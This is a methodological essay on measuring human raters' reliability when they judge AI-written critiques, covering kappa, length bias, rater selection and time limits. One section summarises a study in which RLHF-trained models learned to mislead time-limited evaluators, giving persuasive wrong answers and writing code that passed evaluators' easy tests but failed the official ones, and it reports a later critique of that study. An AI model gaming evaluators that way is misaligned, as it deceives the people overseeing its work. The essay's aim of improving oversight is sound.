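The scientists agreed much less about importance. On the 743 items that both had called correct, they gave the same rating on a three-level scale 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.44. The two coefficients are closer here because the ratings were spread more evenly across the levels.

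Neither coefficient, in its basic form, uses the order of the levels. "Significant" against "Not Significant" counts as one disagreement, and so does "Significant" against "Marginally Significant", though the first is plainly worse. *Weighted kappa* fixes this by giving each disagreement a penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty) / (penalty expected from luck).

The penalty is usually the number of steps between the two answers, or the square of that number. With squares, a disagreement between the ends of a three-level scale is penalised four times as heavily as one between adjacent levels. The researcher should choose the penalty before seeing the ratings, since it can change the result considerably. AC1 also has a weighted version, called AC2.

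The values that Kim and colleagues report for significance fit the unweighted formulas, which treat all disagreements alike, so they may understate how closely the scientists agreed. The scientists disagreed on 298 items. Agreement would rise from 59.9% to 79.9% if every disagreement was by one step and earned half credit, but would stay at 59.9% if every disagreement was between the two ends of the scale. The published counts don't show how many disagreements were of each kind.

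*Krippendorff's alpha* also compares observed with expected disagreement, and it can take the order of the levels into account. It allows any number of raters and works with missing ratings, so it is convenient when each rater sees only some of the critiques. For scores that can be treated as quantities, such as a mark out of 100, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the critiques rather than from the raters or chance. Its "absolute agreement" form falls if one rater is always more generous. An ordinary correlation is unaffected by such a difference. If one rater gives every critique exactly two points more than another, their correlation is 1, although they never give the same score.

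On most of the 1-to-7 scales in the form used for CriticGPT, 4 meant "I'm unsure", so two raters who answer 3 and 5 lean towards opposite conclusions, while two who answer 5 and 7 agree and differ only in confidence. Both pairs are two steps apart and would receive the same penalty. It may be better to group the answers into "no", "unsure" and "yes" and analyse confidence separately.

Because of the cascade, the 59.9% agreement on significance and the 88.0% on evidence cover only the items that passed the earlier questions. Across the whole form, the two scientists gave identical answers to everything they were asked on 448 of the 908 items, or 49%. This low agreement is a concern because the study's headline result counts criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported.

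### When raters share an influence

All these coefficients rise when raters agree more often than chance would predict, even if they agree because the same bias influenced them all.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, describe a small trial in which this may have happened. They took a paper that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025, and that its four original reviewers had scored 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. The team had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique of the paper without a score, then gave the critique to four new people, three researchers and a PhD student, and asked each to score the paper. Two of them chose to read the paper as well. The new scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6.

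Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored everyone near the borderline. This is plausible, but the trial can't show this because it used only one paper, which the researchers had picked partly because its reviewers disagreed so much. Such wide disagreement is unusual, so four new reviewers would probably have agreed more closely even without a critique. The new reviewers were also scoring the paper, not the critique. A better test would use many papers and randomly assign which reviewers see the critique before scoring.

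Raters who judge the same critique can't entirely avoid being influenced in the same way, because they all have to read it. If the critique makes a false claim in a confident and knowledgeable tone, the tone may lead several raters to accept the claim, and their agreement will partly measure how persuasive the critic is. Recording each rater's own view before they read the critique may weaken this effect, as may keeping raters from discussing items until they have submitted their answers.

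The three AI models that rated the 908 items agreed with one another on significance far more than the scientists did, with AC1 values of 0.83 to 0.88 compared with the scientists' 0.44. Agreement between a model and a scientist was only 0.43 to 0.55. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models share a standard that doesn't fully match the human one, and say they have no direct evidence about which is closer to the truth. Replacing two scientists with two of these models would nearly double the agreement coefficient, but that would be no reason to think the ratings had become more accurate.

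### One annotator against an automatic panel

Some studies compare a single human rater with an automatic grader. An example is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which inserted errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning and tested how many of the errors AI reviewers could find. A panel of three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority vote whether each review had caught each error.

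To check the panel, one of the researchers made the same decisions for a randomly chosen astrophysics paper, without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written which review. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions (96.2%), with a kappa of 0.914. Kappa is high this time partly because neither answer was rare. The researcher counted about a third of the flaws as caught.

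In all five disagreements, the panel credited a review with catching a flaw and the researcher did not. Kappa doesn't show this, because its value is much the same whether all five disagreements go in one direction or three go one way and two the other. The direction does affect the detection rate, which on this paper was 34.8% according to the panel and 31.1% according to the researcher. If the researcher was right every time, about one in nine of the detections the panel credited was wrong.

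Five cases are too few to establish a pattern. If each side were equally likely to be the more generous in any disagreement, the same side would be more generous in all five about 6% of the time. There is also no way to tell who was right. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that, with a single annotator, they can't attribute a disagreement to the panel rather than the person. Having a second person annotate the same paper would have helped more here than having the first annotate another, because the researchers could have seen whether both people rejected what the panel accepted.

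The check also covered only the easier of the panel's two kinds of judgment. When the models decided whether a review had caught an inserted flaw, they had a description of the flaw, and correlations between pairs of models were between 0.90 and 0.93. A similar panel decided whether general complaints about unaltered papers identified real problems or were false alarms. It had no answer key, and the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. For these yes-or-no verdicts, kappa was almost the same as the correlation. No human checked the false-alarm verdicts, so the kappa of 0.914 does not support the same study's false-positive rates.

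Contractors judging CriticGPT's critiques also agreed more with each other when they had a reference flaw. A high agreement coefficient for questions with an answer key shouldn't be assumed to hold for questions without one.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

The agreement analysis by Kim and colleagues compares different scientists with each other, and the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues compares one person with a panel. Neither comparison shows whether the same rater would judge a criticism the same way a few months later.

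It is hard to know what to do about disagreement without knowing how often each scientist would repeat their own answers. Suppose all the scientists had the same standards, but through haste or misreading each gave an answer they would not normally give on 7.7% of items. Two of them would then match on 85.8% of items, as observed, and each would match their own earlier answers at the same rate. The researchers could then collect more ratings per item and take the majority. Suppose instead that each scientist would repeat 98% of their answers. Most of the disagreement would then come from lasting differences in knowledge or standards. More ratings would reveal those differences but not resolve them, so the researchers would do better to clarify the instructions or choose raters differently.

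A study can easily test whether raters agree with themselves by showing each rater some of the same items again a few weeks later, unmarked and mixed in with new ones. The main difficulty is that a rater who remembers an earlier answer may simply repeat it, which makes self-agreement look too high. A longer gap and less memorable items both help. Asking raters both times for the one-line record of what they checked would also show whether they had looked at the evidence again.

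Which items are repeated also matters. If a rater rejects 11% of items, a random sample of 100 contains only about 11 rejections, too few to show whether the rater rejects items consistently. It would be better to repeat 50 items that the rater rejected and 50 that the rater accepted, for example, and report the two results separately. Suppose the rater again accepts 48 of the 50 accepted items but again rejects only 25 of the 50 rejected ones. In a random sample with 11% rejections, those rates would still give an overall self-agreement of about 91%, even though half of the rater's "Not Correct" answers had changed.

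## Choosing raters and allowing for their biases

Extra ratings don't resolve disagreements that come from lasting differences in what raters know or expect, so a researcher has to consider whom to ask. Contractors are quick to hire but may not know the subject, while domain experts are scarce. The people who wrote the criticised work know it best, but they have a stake in the verdict. Outside reviewers, who work in the same broad field but neither wrote nor reviewed the work, have no stake in the verdict but know the work in less detail.

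### Contractors and domain experts

McAleese and colleagues hired contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. That is enough to check many claims about ordinary code, especially by running it, but often not enough to check a claim about an unfamiliar library. The contractors' own critiques showed that they sometimes lacked the knowledge they needed. They could decline tasks but declined only 4%, typically because a task was broken or not in English, so this option doesn't seem to have filtered out unfamiliar subjects.

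One of CriticGPT's sample critiques, of a program that encrypts text with the Python library pycryptodome, shows the difficulty. CriticGPT objected that the program imports the library as `Crypto` instead of its "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`, and so risks a clash with an older, insecure library. It also objected that the program discards the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is an invented flaw, but they don't say which.

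The objection about the tag is right, and a contractor could confirm it by seeing that the decryption function never checks a tag. The objection about the name is at best half right. pycryptodome installs as `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package, although a clash with the older library is possible. A contractor could settle this by reading the library's documentation, but not from general experience with Python. Contractors can therefore make up for some missing knowledge if they have time and a reason to look.

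The quality checks on the contractors' work were sensible. Contractors wrote rationales, had detailed instructions on what each answer meant, and could ask questions in a chat channel. A median of 14% of each contractor's tasks also got a second look. But spot checks at this rate are better at finding careless contractors than at correcting ratings, because about 86% of the mistakes are never checked. Even finding careless contractors can take a while. If a contractor gets one task in ten wrong, a checker who looks at 7 of their first 50 tasks has only about a 52% chance of seeing a bad one. And a checker who doesn't know the library may accept the same false claim the contractor did.

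Using domain experts takes more effort, much of it spent finding them. Kim and colleagues spent from September 2025 to April 2026 recruiting their 45 scientists by cold email, and gave each at least a month to finish a paper. These scientists made judgments that no contractor could have made, such as the physicist's remark that CERN doesn't expect authors to publish their calibration data. But even experts may not check everything. One was impressed when GPT-5.2 found that a paper's equations were inconsistent with its code, and admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes too long. This is a gap because many of the AI reviewers' best criticisms relied on code.

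The scientists also had no training or calibration session. They received written guidelines and could contact the corresponding author with questions. The guidelines described a "Significant" criticism as one that is insightful and helpful for improving the paper, so each scientist had to decide how insightful a criticism needed to be. This may explain some of their disagreement about significance, though scientists from the same field could well have disagreed even after training.

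### The NeurIPS 2022 study

The best evidence on authors and outside reviewers as raters concerns critiques written by people. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, to judge the reviews of submitted papers. The evaluators were:

- 3,429 authors, who judged the reviews of their own papers;
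- 2,395 reviewers, who judged the other reviews of a paper they had reviewed;
- 493 meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers;
- 1,423 outside reviewers, whom the researchers matched to papers by comparing each paper's text with the person's past publications.

These 7,740 people made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. They gave each review an overall score from 1 to 7. They also rated, from −2 to 2, how strongly they agreed that it showed an understanding of the paper, covered everything it should, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback. All were unpaid volunteers, and they judged the reviews before the conference announced its decisions.

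When two evaluators scored the same pair of reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the question and excluding ties. Random scores would have produced 50%. Differences in strictness can't explain the disagreement, since a strict evaluator marks down both reviews. If every pair has a true order and evaluators err independently at the same rate, a disagreement rate of 30% means each evaluator gets about 18% of the pairs wrong.

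Goldberg and colleagues point out that reviewers of papers at the 2016 conference disagreed about as often (25% to 30%). So judging a review's overall quality does not seem much easier than judging a paper's. Evaluators also weighed the four criteria differently. When the researchers fitted a single rule for turning the criteria into an overall score, actual scores differed from the rule's predictions by about 0.45 points on average.

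These scores do reflect, to some extent, whether a review finds real flaws. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which medical editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. The editors' ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws the reviewers had reported.

### Length

Longer reviews often get better scores, but they may also contain more information. To test the effect of length alone, Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial. They chose one review at random for each of ten papers and padded it by hand. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in material from the paper's abstract, wrote out the multiple-choice answers as sentences, and introduced each point at length. This lengthened the average review from 268 words to 755 without adding information. The researchers then showed each of 458 outside reviewers either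 the original or the padded version of one review.

The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. If one score is picked at random for each version of the same review, the padded version's score has a 64% chance of being higher, counting ties as half. Padding raised scores by 0.39 points among meta-reviewers, who are more experienced, and by 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but the 124 meta-reviewers are too few to show that they were less susceptible to the bias.

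Padding raised coverage scores the most, by 0.83 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for the other criteria. The rating form may explain part of this, because it described good coverage as commenting on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and the padding added the reviewer's ratings of these to the text. However, the original reviews also displayed those ratings, separately from the text. Researchers should still be especially careful with questions about completeness, because raters already struggle to notice omissions and a long critique may reassure them that nothing is missing.

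This matters for AI critiques because they tend to be long. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), fully AI-written reviews at the ICLR machine learning conference averaged 507 words, compared with 424 for the others. Reviews from an AI agent told to write a detailed, structured review averaged 1,341 words. In the part of the CriticGPT training data that included human critiques, the human critiques averaged 126 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the AI critiques averaged 310.

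Goldberg and colleagues tested only human-written reviews, though, so it is an inference that length also inflates the scores of AI critiques. They also recruited their outside reviewers in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Raters who have since read a lot of wordy AI text may have become less impressed by length, or may even penalise it. Extra length also isn't always padding. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include nitpicks and invented flaws. They told contractors to favour concise critiques in the overall rating, which is a reasonable precaution, but they didn't test whether it worked.

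### Authors' own papers

A paper's author is well placed to check some of a critique's claims. If the critique says the paper never corrects for a certain bias, the author can point to the line where it does. But when Goldberg and colleagues asked authors how good the reviews of their papers were, the answers depended heavily on whether the reviewer liked the paper.

The researchers compared 418 pairs of reviews in which one review recommended accepting the paper, the other recommended rejecting it, and the same author had scored both. The longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter, and the two reviews' average scores from people other than the authors were within a point of each other. The authors scored the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average, on a seven-point scale. The other groups of evaluators showed no strong tendency to prefer favourable reviews.

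A good deal of the gap between authors' scores for favourable and negative reviews seems likely to come from gratitude or resentment. Negative reviews may also misunderstand the paper more often, which outsiders can't see and matching on their scores wouldn't reveal. But a misunderstanding shouldn't affect whether a review covers the required topics, and authors scored favourable reviews almost a full point higher on coverage too (on the five-point scale). The gap appeared even though authors had nothing to gain, as their scores affected neither the reviewers nor the decisions.

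The same bias could affect programmers who rate critiques of their own code. This is also an inference, and the effect may be weaker when a programmer is told about a missing bracket than when a researcher's paper is rejected.

### How many raters a critique needs

Goldberg and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the reviews and how much from the evaluators. They modelled each score as

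y = f + b + e,

where f is the quality of the review, b is the evaluator's general generosity, and e is everything peculiar to this evaluator's view of this review. The variance of f was 0.581. For outside reviewers, the variance of b was 0.441 times as large as that of f, and the variance of e was 1.467 times as large. Strictness and generosity are therefore the smaller problem.

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from f. For one rating by an outside reviewer, it is

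1 / (1 + 0.441 + 1.467) ≈ 0.34.

If n outside reviewers rate the same critique and the researcher takes the average, the errors partly cancel and the reliability becomes

n / (n + 0.441 + 1.467).

Three raters give a reliability of about 0.61. Reaching 0.8 requires eight raters, and reaching 0.9 requires 18. The table shows the same calculation for other evaluators.

| Evaluator | Variance of b, relative to f | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of three | Ratings needed for 0.8 |
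|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.441 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |
| Other reviewers of the same paper | 0.432 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |
| Meta-reviewers | 0.458 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |
| Authors | 0.780 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 9 |
| Outside reviewers who each rate every critique | cancels out | 0.41 | 0.67 | 6 |

The last row is for a study that only compares critiques with each other. If the same people rate all of them, a generous rater raises every score equally, so b does not affect the comparison.

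This assumes that raters' errors are independent. The model can't separate quality from a bias that all raters share, so a common taste for long reviews would count as part of f, and adding raters would not remove it. The padding in the trial raised scores by 0.56 points, or about three quarters of the standard deviation of f. That would lift an average review above about 77% of the others.

The figures also come from overall scores at one conference. A narrow question, such as whether a critique mentions a reference flaw, probably needs fewer raters.

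Eight ratings per critique make sense if the individual scores matter, for example because someone will use them to reward reviewers, but are wasteful if the aim is only to compare the average quality of two critics. If a researcher can afford 240 ratings of each critic, eight ratings for each of 30 critiques would give an average with a standard error of about 0.15 points, while one rating for each of 240 critiques would reduce it to 0.08. The second plan requires raters to read more papers or programs, so each rating may cost more. It also produces no repeated ratings for estimating agreement, so it is worth having a second person rate some of the critiques.

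### Satisfaction with AI reviews at AAAI-26

Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members at the AAAI-26 conference to judge both the human and the AI reviews. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2.

The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49). Respondents also found the AI reviews more thorough (0.48). But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38), make technical errors (0.22) and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't.

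Participation was voluntary, and responses covered at most 9% of the conference's 22,977 AI reviews. Authors' responses covered at most 2.5%. If people who found the reviews useful were 2.7 times as likely to respond as people who didn't, the two groups would be equally large among all conference participants. Nobody knows whether that happened or whether annoyed people were more likely to respond. Statistical significance doesn't rule out this possible bias, because it accounts only for chance.

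The pooled comparison is also a problem because different people judged the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose that, for both kinds of review, agreement with a positive statement averaged 0.2 among authors and 0.8 among committee members. The AI reviews would then score 0.22 points higher even though neither group preferred them. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also analysing the two groups separately, and found larger differences among authors than among committee members.

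The NeurIPS results would lead one to expect that pattern. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so an author could resent a human reviewer for recommending rejection but not the AI. Authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, so disappointment can't fully explain the result. But an accepted paper can still have a hostile reviewer, so it would have been better to compare the AI review separately with human reviews that recommended acceptance and those that recommended rejection. Thoroughness also resembles the coverage question, on which padding had the largest effect, and excessive length was among the most common complaints about the AI reviews.

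Satisfaction ratings are good evidence about the reader's experience but much weaker evidence about whether a review is correct. If respondents call the reviews too long or too focused on trivia, the developers should listen. But an author who agrees that a review "accurately identified technical errors" may have checked them or may only have found them convincing. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching, while 49.4% said it overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper, so many people who called the AI reviews useful must have had some other benefit in mind.

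### Setting up a rating study

Different raters should usually answer different questions. Contractors can test claims about how a program behaves and check whether a critique mentions a reference flaw. They should say whether they know the library, and if they choose "cannot tell", the item should go to someone who knows it. Domain experts are most valuable for judging importance and the norms of a field. Authors can say where their paper already answers a criticism, as long as they cite the passage and someone else reads it. They shouldn't choose the best critique of their own work.

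Matching raters to papers by broad field is too loose for some criticisms. Kim and colleagues let scientists choose from a list of papers, which relies on people knowing their own limits. Goldberg and colleagues matched outside reviewers by the text of their publications, which takes less work but can pair a paper with someone who merely uses the same vocabulary. A researcher could use text matching to draw up a shortlist, then ask each person which of the paper's methods they have used.

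Raters also shouldn't know whether a person or an AI wrote a critique. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) showed 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with true labels, false labels or none. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of supposedly human writing. AI models acting as judges had a bias of 34.3 points, so automatic graders need blinding too. Literary style differs greatly from bug reports, and an AI label could just as well make a critique of code seem more trustworthy. In either case, the label would affect the score for reasons unrelated to the text.

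McAleese and colleagues hid the source of each critique from their contractors, but Kim and colleagues' form labelled the AI reviewers as AI. Removing the label wouldn't have been enough to hide the source, because the AI criticisms came in a fixed layout of claims, quotations and comments while the human ones were plain paragraphs. Researchers can put all critiques into the same layout without changing their wording, and ask raters at the end to guess who wrote each one. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should report that.

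Length bias is harder to deal with, because a longer critique may also be better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared two ways of judging AI outputs. In its original data, the longer text was also the better one in 99.3% of pairs, so raters who simply preferred longer texts would have looked like good judges. The researchers then had a model write longer versions of the weaker texts and asked the same people to judge again. This didn't isolate the bias either, because the new versions may have differed in substance as well as length.

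A researcher can also adjust for length statistically. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), AI reviews led human ones by 0.65 points on a quality score, and adjusting for length removed about 74% of the lead. The scores seem to have come from a language model, so this result is weak evidence about human raters. The adjustment overcorrects if the AI reviews were longer because they made more good points, since it then removes credit they deserved. It is therefore best to report the results with and without the adjustment, and to repeat the comparison using only critiques of similar length.

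The most direct approach is to repeat the padding trial on the study's own raters. The researcher pads some critiques without adding anything useful and randomly assigns raters to the original or the padded version. If scores vary as much as they did at NeurIPS, about 56 ratings of each version give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.56 points.

Researchers can calibrate raters before and after the main study. Beforehand, all raters should judge the same few critiques, some with known answers, and discuss where they read the instructions differently. They should not discuss the critiques they will rate later. Afterwards, the researcher can use shared critiques to estimate how generous each rater is, and subtract that estimate from the rater's scores. Based on the NeurIPS figures for outside reviewers, ten shared critiques would capture about 75% of the variation in generosity, assuming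 the researcher knows the quality of those critiques fairly well.

Even a perfect correction for raters' biases would raise the reliability of a single rating only from 0.34 to 0.41, because most of the error comes from how a rater judges a particular critique. Discussing the instructions might reduce that error too, but only if the error comes from misunderstanding the instructions rather than from haste or unfamiliarity with the subject.

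## Setting time limits and accounting for difficulty

Raters who know the subject can still misjudge a criticism because they ran out of time or patience. One AI-written criticism from the study by Kim and colleagues illustrates the work involved. The paper under review describes a way to simulate how molecules move with less computation by building on a growing stock of earlier calculations. The AI reviewer objected that a central equation can become impossible to solve reliably when some of the stored calculations are nearly the same, and that the paper's code contains no safeguard against this.

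To check this claim properly, the rater has to understand the method well enough to see what the equation does, find the function in the submitted code that solves it, and run that function on nearly identical inputs. The rater also has to search the rest of the code for a safeguard, because the reviewer said there was none. If the form also asks about omissions, the rater has to read the rest of the paper too.

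When time is short, raters probably drop the search for omissions first, because it has no natural end and a rater who skips it can still answer "nothing missed". They probably stop testing the critic's claims next, and instead confirm that the quoted line is where the critic said it would be and decide whether the claim sounds right. They still have to read the critique, so hurried raters rely most on the text that the critic controls.

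This order is an inference, since no study of critique rating seems to have timed the steps separately, but some evidence fits it. Kim and colleagues note that human reviewers who are short of time often skip checking the literature and inspecting code. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), clinicians judged errors that AI models claimed to have found in AI-written medical notes. Claims that a clinician could settle from a supplied quotation took under 90 seconds. The one claim that something was absent required checking the whole transcript and took longest. The sample is tiny, but Fox and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that time should be budgeted by type of claim rather than at a flat rate.

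### How long raters spend on critiques

Kim and colleagues' scientists made 3,868 judgments in 469 hours, counting both ratings of items rated twice, which averages a little over seven minutes per judgment. This figure is approximate because the paper also reports that a set of ratings took about three hours, while 469 hours over 109 sets is 4.3 hours per set. At three hours per set, the average falls to about five minutes per judgment.

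Both averages include reading the paper. The main text averaged 8,820 words, which takes 37 minutes at an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, and a set contained about 35 items. That leaves four to six minutes per item, including any time spent on supplementary files or code. The item about the equation is roughly 400 words long, so reading it once takes nearly two of those minutes. Many items are far easier, and a scientist could have spent half an hour on a hard claim and still averaged four to six minutes per item. Still, few scientists could have tested many claims about code by running it.

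The scientists chose how long to spend, and these seven minutes were not a set limit. They had at least a month for each paper but were limited by how much of their own time they were willing to give, so a longer deadline probably wouldn't have changed much.

The raters in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* took 5 to 15 minutes on average to judge a critique of a short philosophical or political argument. Both texts fit on a page, and there was no code or data to check. The raters gave each critique seven scores, so the task isn't equivalent to judging a claim about a scientific paper. But the comparison suggests that seven minutes is a modest allowance for judging such a claim, which involves much more text.

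Contractors working for McAleese and colleagues took about 50 minutes to critique a piece of code, and they could run the code and consult manuals. The programs were short, averaging under 400 tokens in the training data. The 50 minutes is a better guide to how long a proper search for omissions takes than to how long rating a critique should take, because writing a critique from scratch involves the same search.

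The contractors had 50 minutes but still caught far fewer inserted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and less because of gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs. People may stop looking once they have found something to report, and a longer time limit won't help with that.

### The competition-code experiment

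McAleese and colleagues also tested people on problems that were too hard for many of them. This is evidence about judging programs with the help of critiques, not about rating the critiques themselves.

The researchers used programming-competition problems with test suites that show whether a solution works. They sampled solutions from ChatGPT until they had pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed, then sampled an AI critique of each solution. Contractors from the same pool as before had 20 minutes to pick the solution that passed, and they couldn't run any code.

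The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The critiques gave no significant help, though the plotted results show a small improvement. Since guessing is right half the time, low accuracy on such a task is worse than it looks. If a contractor works out the answer for a share s of the pairs and guesses the rest, the expected accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2.

An accuracy of 60% would therefore mean that the contractor had worked out only one pair in five.

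McAleese and colleagues suspect the critics failed because much less computing power went into the critiques than into the solutions. The researchers had to sample many solutions to find problems that contractors would struggle with within a reasonable time limit. They sampled only one critique of each solution, from an early critic that lacked the search procedure CriticGPT later used to choose its best critique. That critic couldn't spot the bugs in solutions to such hard problems. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving the critic substantially more computing power.

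Other explanations are possible. If a critic finds fault with every solution, its critiques don't help a contractor choose between two of them. Reading two critiques also takes part of the 20 minutes, and a contractor who can't run code has no quick way to check a critic's claims. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by giving some contractors only true criticisms and letting others run the programs.

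A current model would probably find many of the bugs that this critic missed. The contractors' difficulty is likely to last longer. But they all had the same 20 minutes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they failed on hard problems for lack of time or lack of skill. McAleese and colleagues mention in passing that an extremely short limit would also have made the task challenging. An easy problem with too short a limit can therefore produce the same low accuracy as a hard problem with a fair one.

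### Judging persuasive answers in three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied people who judged answers under tighter time limits. This study had no critiques either, although some answers came with an argument in their favour. The researchers trained small language models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

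In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They could consult the source text, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens. Reading all of it in three minutes would require about 1,250 words a minute, five times an ordinary reading speed, so they had to search for relevant passages or trust the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run test cases.

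The important measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
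| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%. These are percentage points. As relative increases they would be 59% and 62%.

The raters made an effort. In the reading task, they earned twice as much for a correct judgment and used the full three minutes. In the programming task, they spent an average of 540 of the 600 seconds allowed on programs from before the training and 558 on programs from after it. But even before the training, raters in the reading task were wrong 42.9% of the time (in the first setting), when guessing would make them wrong about half the time. Afterwards they were wrong 58.5% of the time.

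Instead of checking programs fully, the programmers in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers copied this habit in training by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests. The trained model then wrote tangled programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

Wen and colleagues also report that different programmers' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, but with the truth at 0.49. If the programmers' errors had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated at only 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The programmers must have made many of the same mistakes, as people do when they all run the same easy tests or find the same programs hard.

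In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later found serious problems in how the models were trained. In the reading task, the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, but according to Chandna and colleagues the original paper doesn't mention this.

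This badly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It does less damage to the evidence about raters, because they had the complete story. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The remaining finding is that people with a few minutes accepted a large share of wrong answers, and accepted more when the answers were more persuasive. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their results can't show how much longer people would have needed.

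### Why agreement is a poor guide to timing

No study appears to have measured agreement among raters of critiques after randomly assigning them different time limits or grading the criticisms by difficulty, so any claim about how time affects their agreement is an inference. In a simple model, giving raters more time can reduce their agreement, contrary to the natural guess.

Take a false criticism that sounds right. Suppose a share s of raters manage to test it in the time allowed and reject it, while the rest run out of time and accept it. The share of correct ratings is s, and the chance that two raters agree is

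s² + (1 − s)².

| Raters who finish the test | Correct ratings | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If researchers extend the time limit so that half of the raters finish instead of none, the ratings become more accurate, but agreement falls from 100% to 50%. Researchers who run a pilot and choose the limit with the highest agreement could therefore pick one under which no rater finishes checking. Making the criticism harder to check has the opposite effect, so two studies could both report 68% agreement even though raters in one are right four times as often as in the other.

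Raters who run out of time accept true criticisms as well as false ones, so their correct answers on the true ones hide their errors. If only one criticism in ten is false, overall agreement never drops below 95%. If raters were told to reject anything doubtful, as Kim and colleagues told theirs, they would wrongly reject true criticisms instead.

An experiment on labelling text gives this some indirect support. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 text fragments. When the researchers hid the labels, the work took about 50% longer and agreement fell slightly. The researchers went back to showing the labels, which saved time, but agreement may have been higher only because both people relied on the same suggestions. With two people and 40 fragments, the small drop could also be due to chance.

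### A pilot that varies time and difficulty separately

A small factorial experiment, which tests every combination of time limit and difficulty, can show which of the two is the problem. The following version is for critiques of code and uses 20 short programs of similar length.

For each program, the researcher prepares an easy criticism, which a rater can settle from the quoted line, and a hard one, which requires tracing several functions or consulting documentation. Half of the criticisms at each level are false. Both levels use the same programs because otherwise the hard criticisms may belong to longer programs. Before the pilot, two experts with no time limit confirm which criticisms are true and record how long they spend on each. If an "easy" criticism takes them 20 minutes, the researcher replaces it.

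Each of 24 raters sees every program once, with either the easy or the hard criticism. They get 10 minutes to read the program before the criticism appears, then either 5 or 15 minutes, chosen at random, to judge the criticism. The separate reading time is there so that slow readers aren't mistaken for poor testers. Each criticism receives six ratings under each time limit, for a total of 480 ratings. If everyone uses the full time, the pilot takes 160 hours, or just under seven hours per rater. Raters should receive the same pay whether or not they finish early.

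The researcher then compares accuracy in the four combinations of time and difficulty, looking at true and false criticisms separately:

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The longer limit helps only on hard criticisms | Raters can do the test but run out of time | Allow more time for that type of claim |
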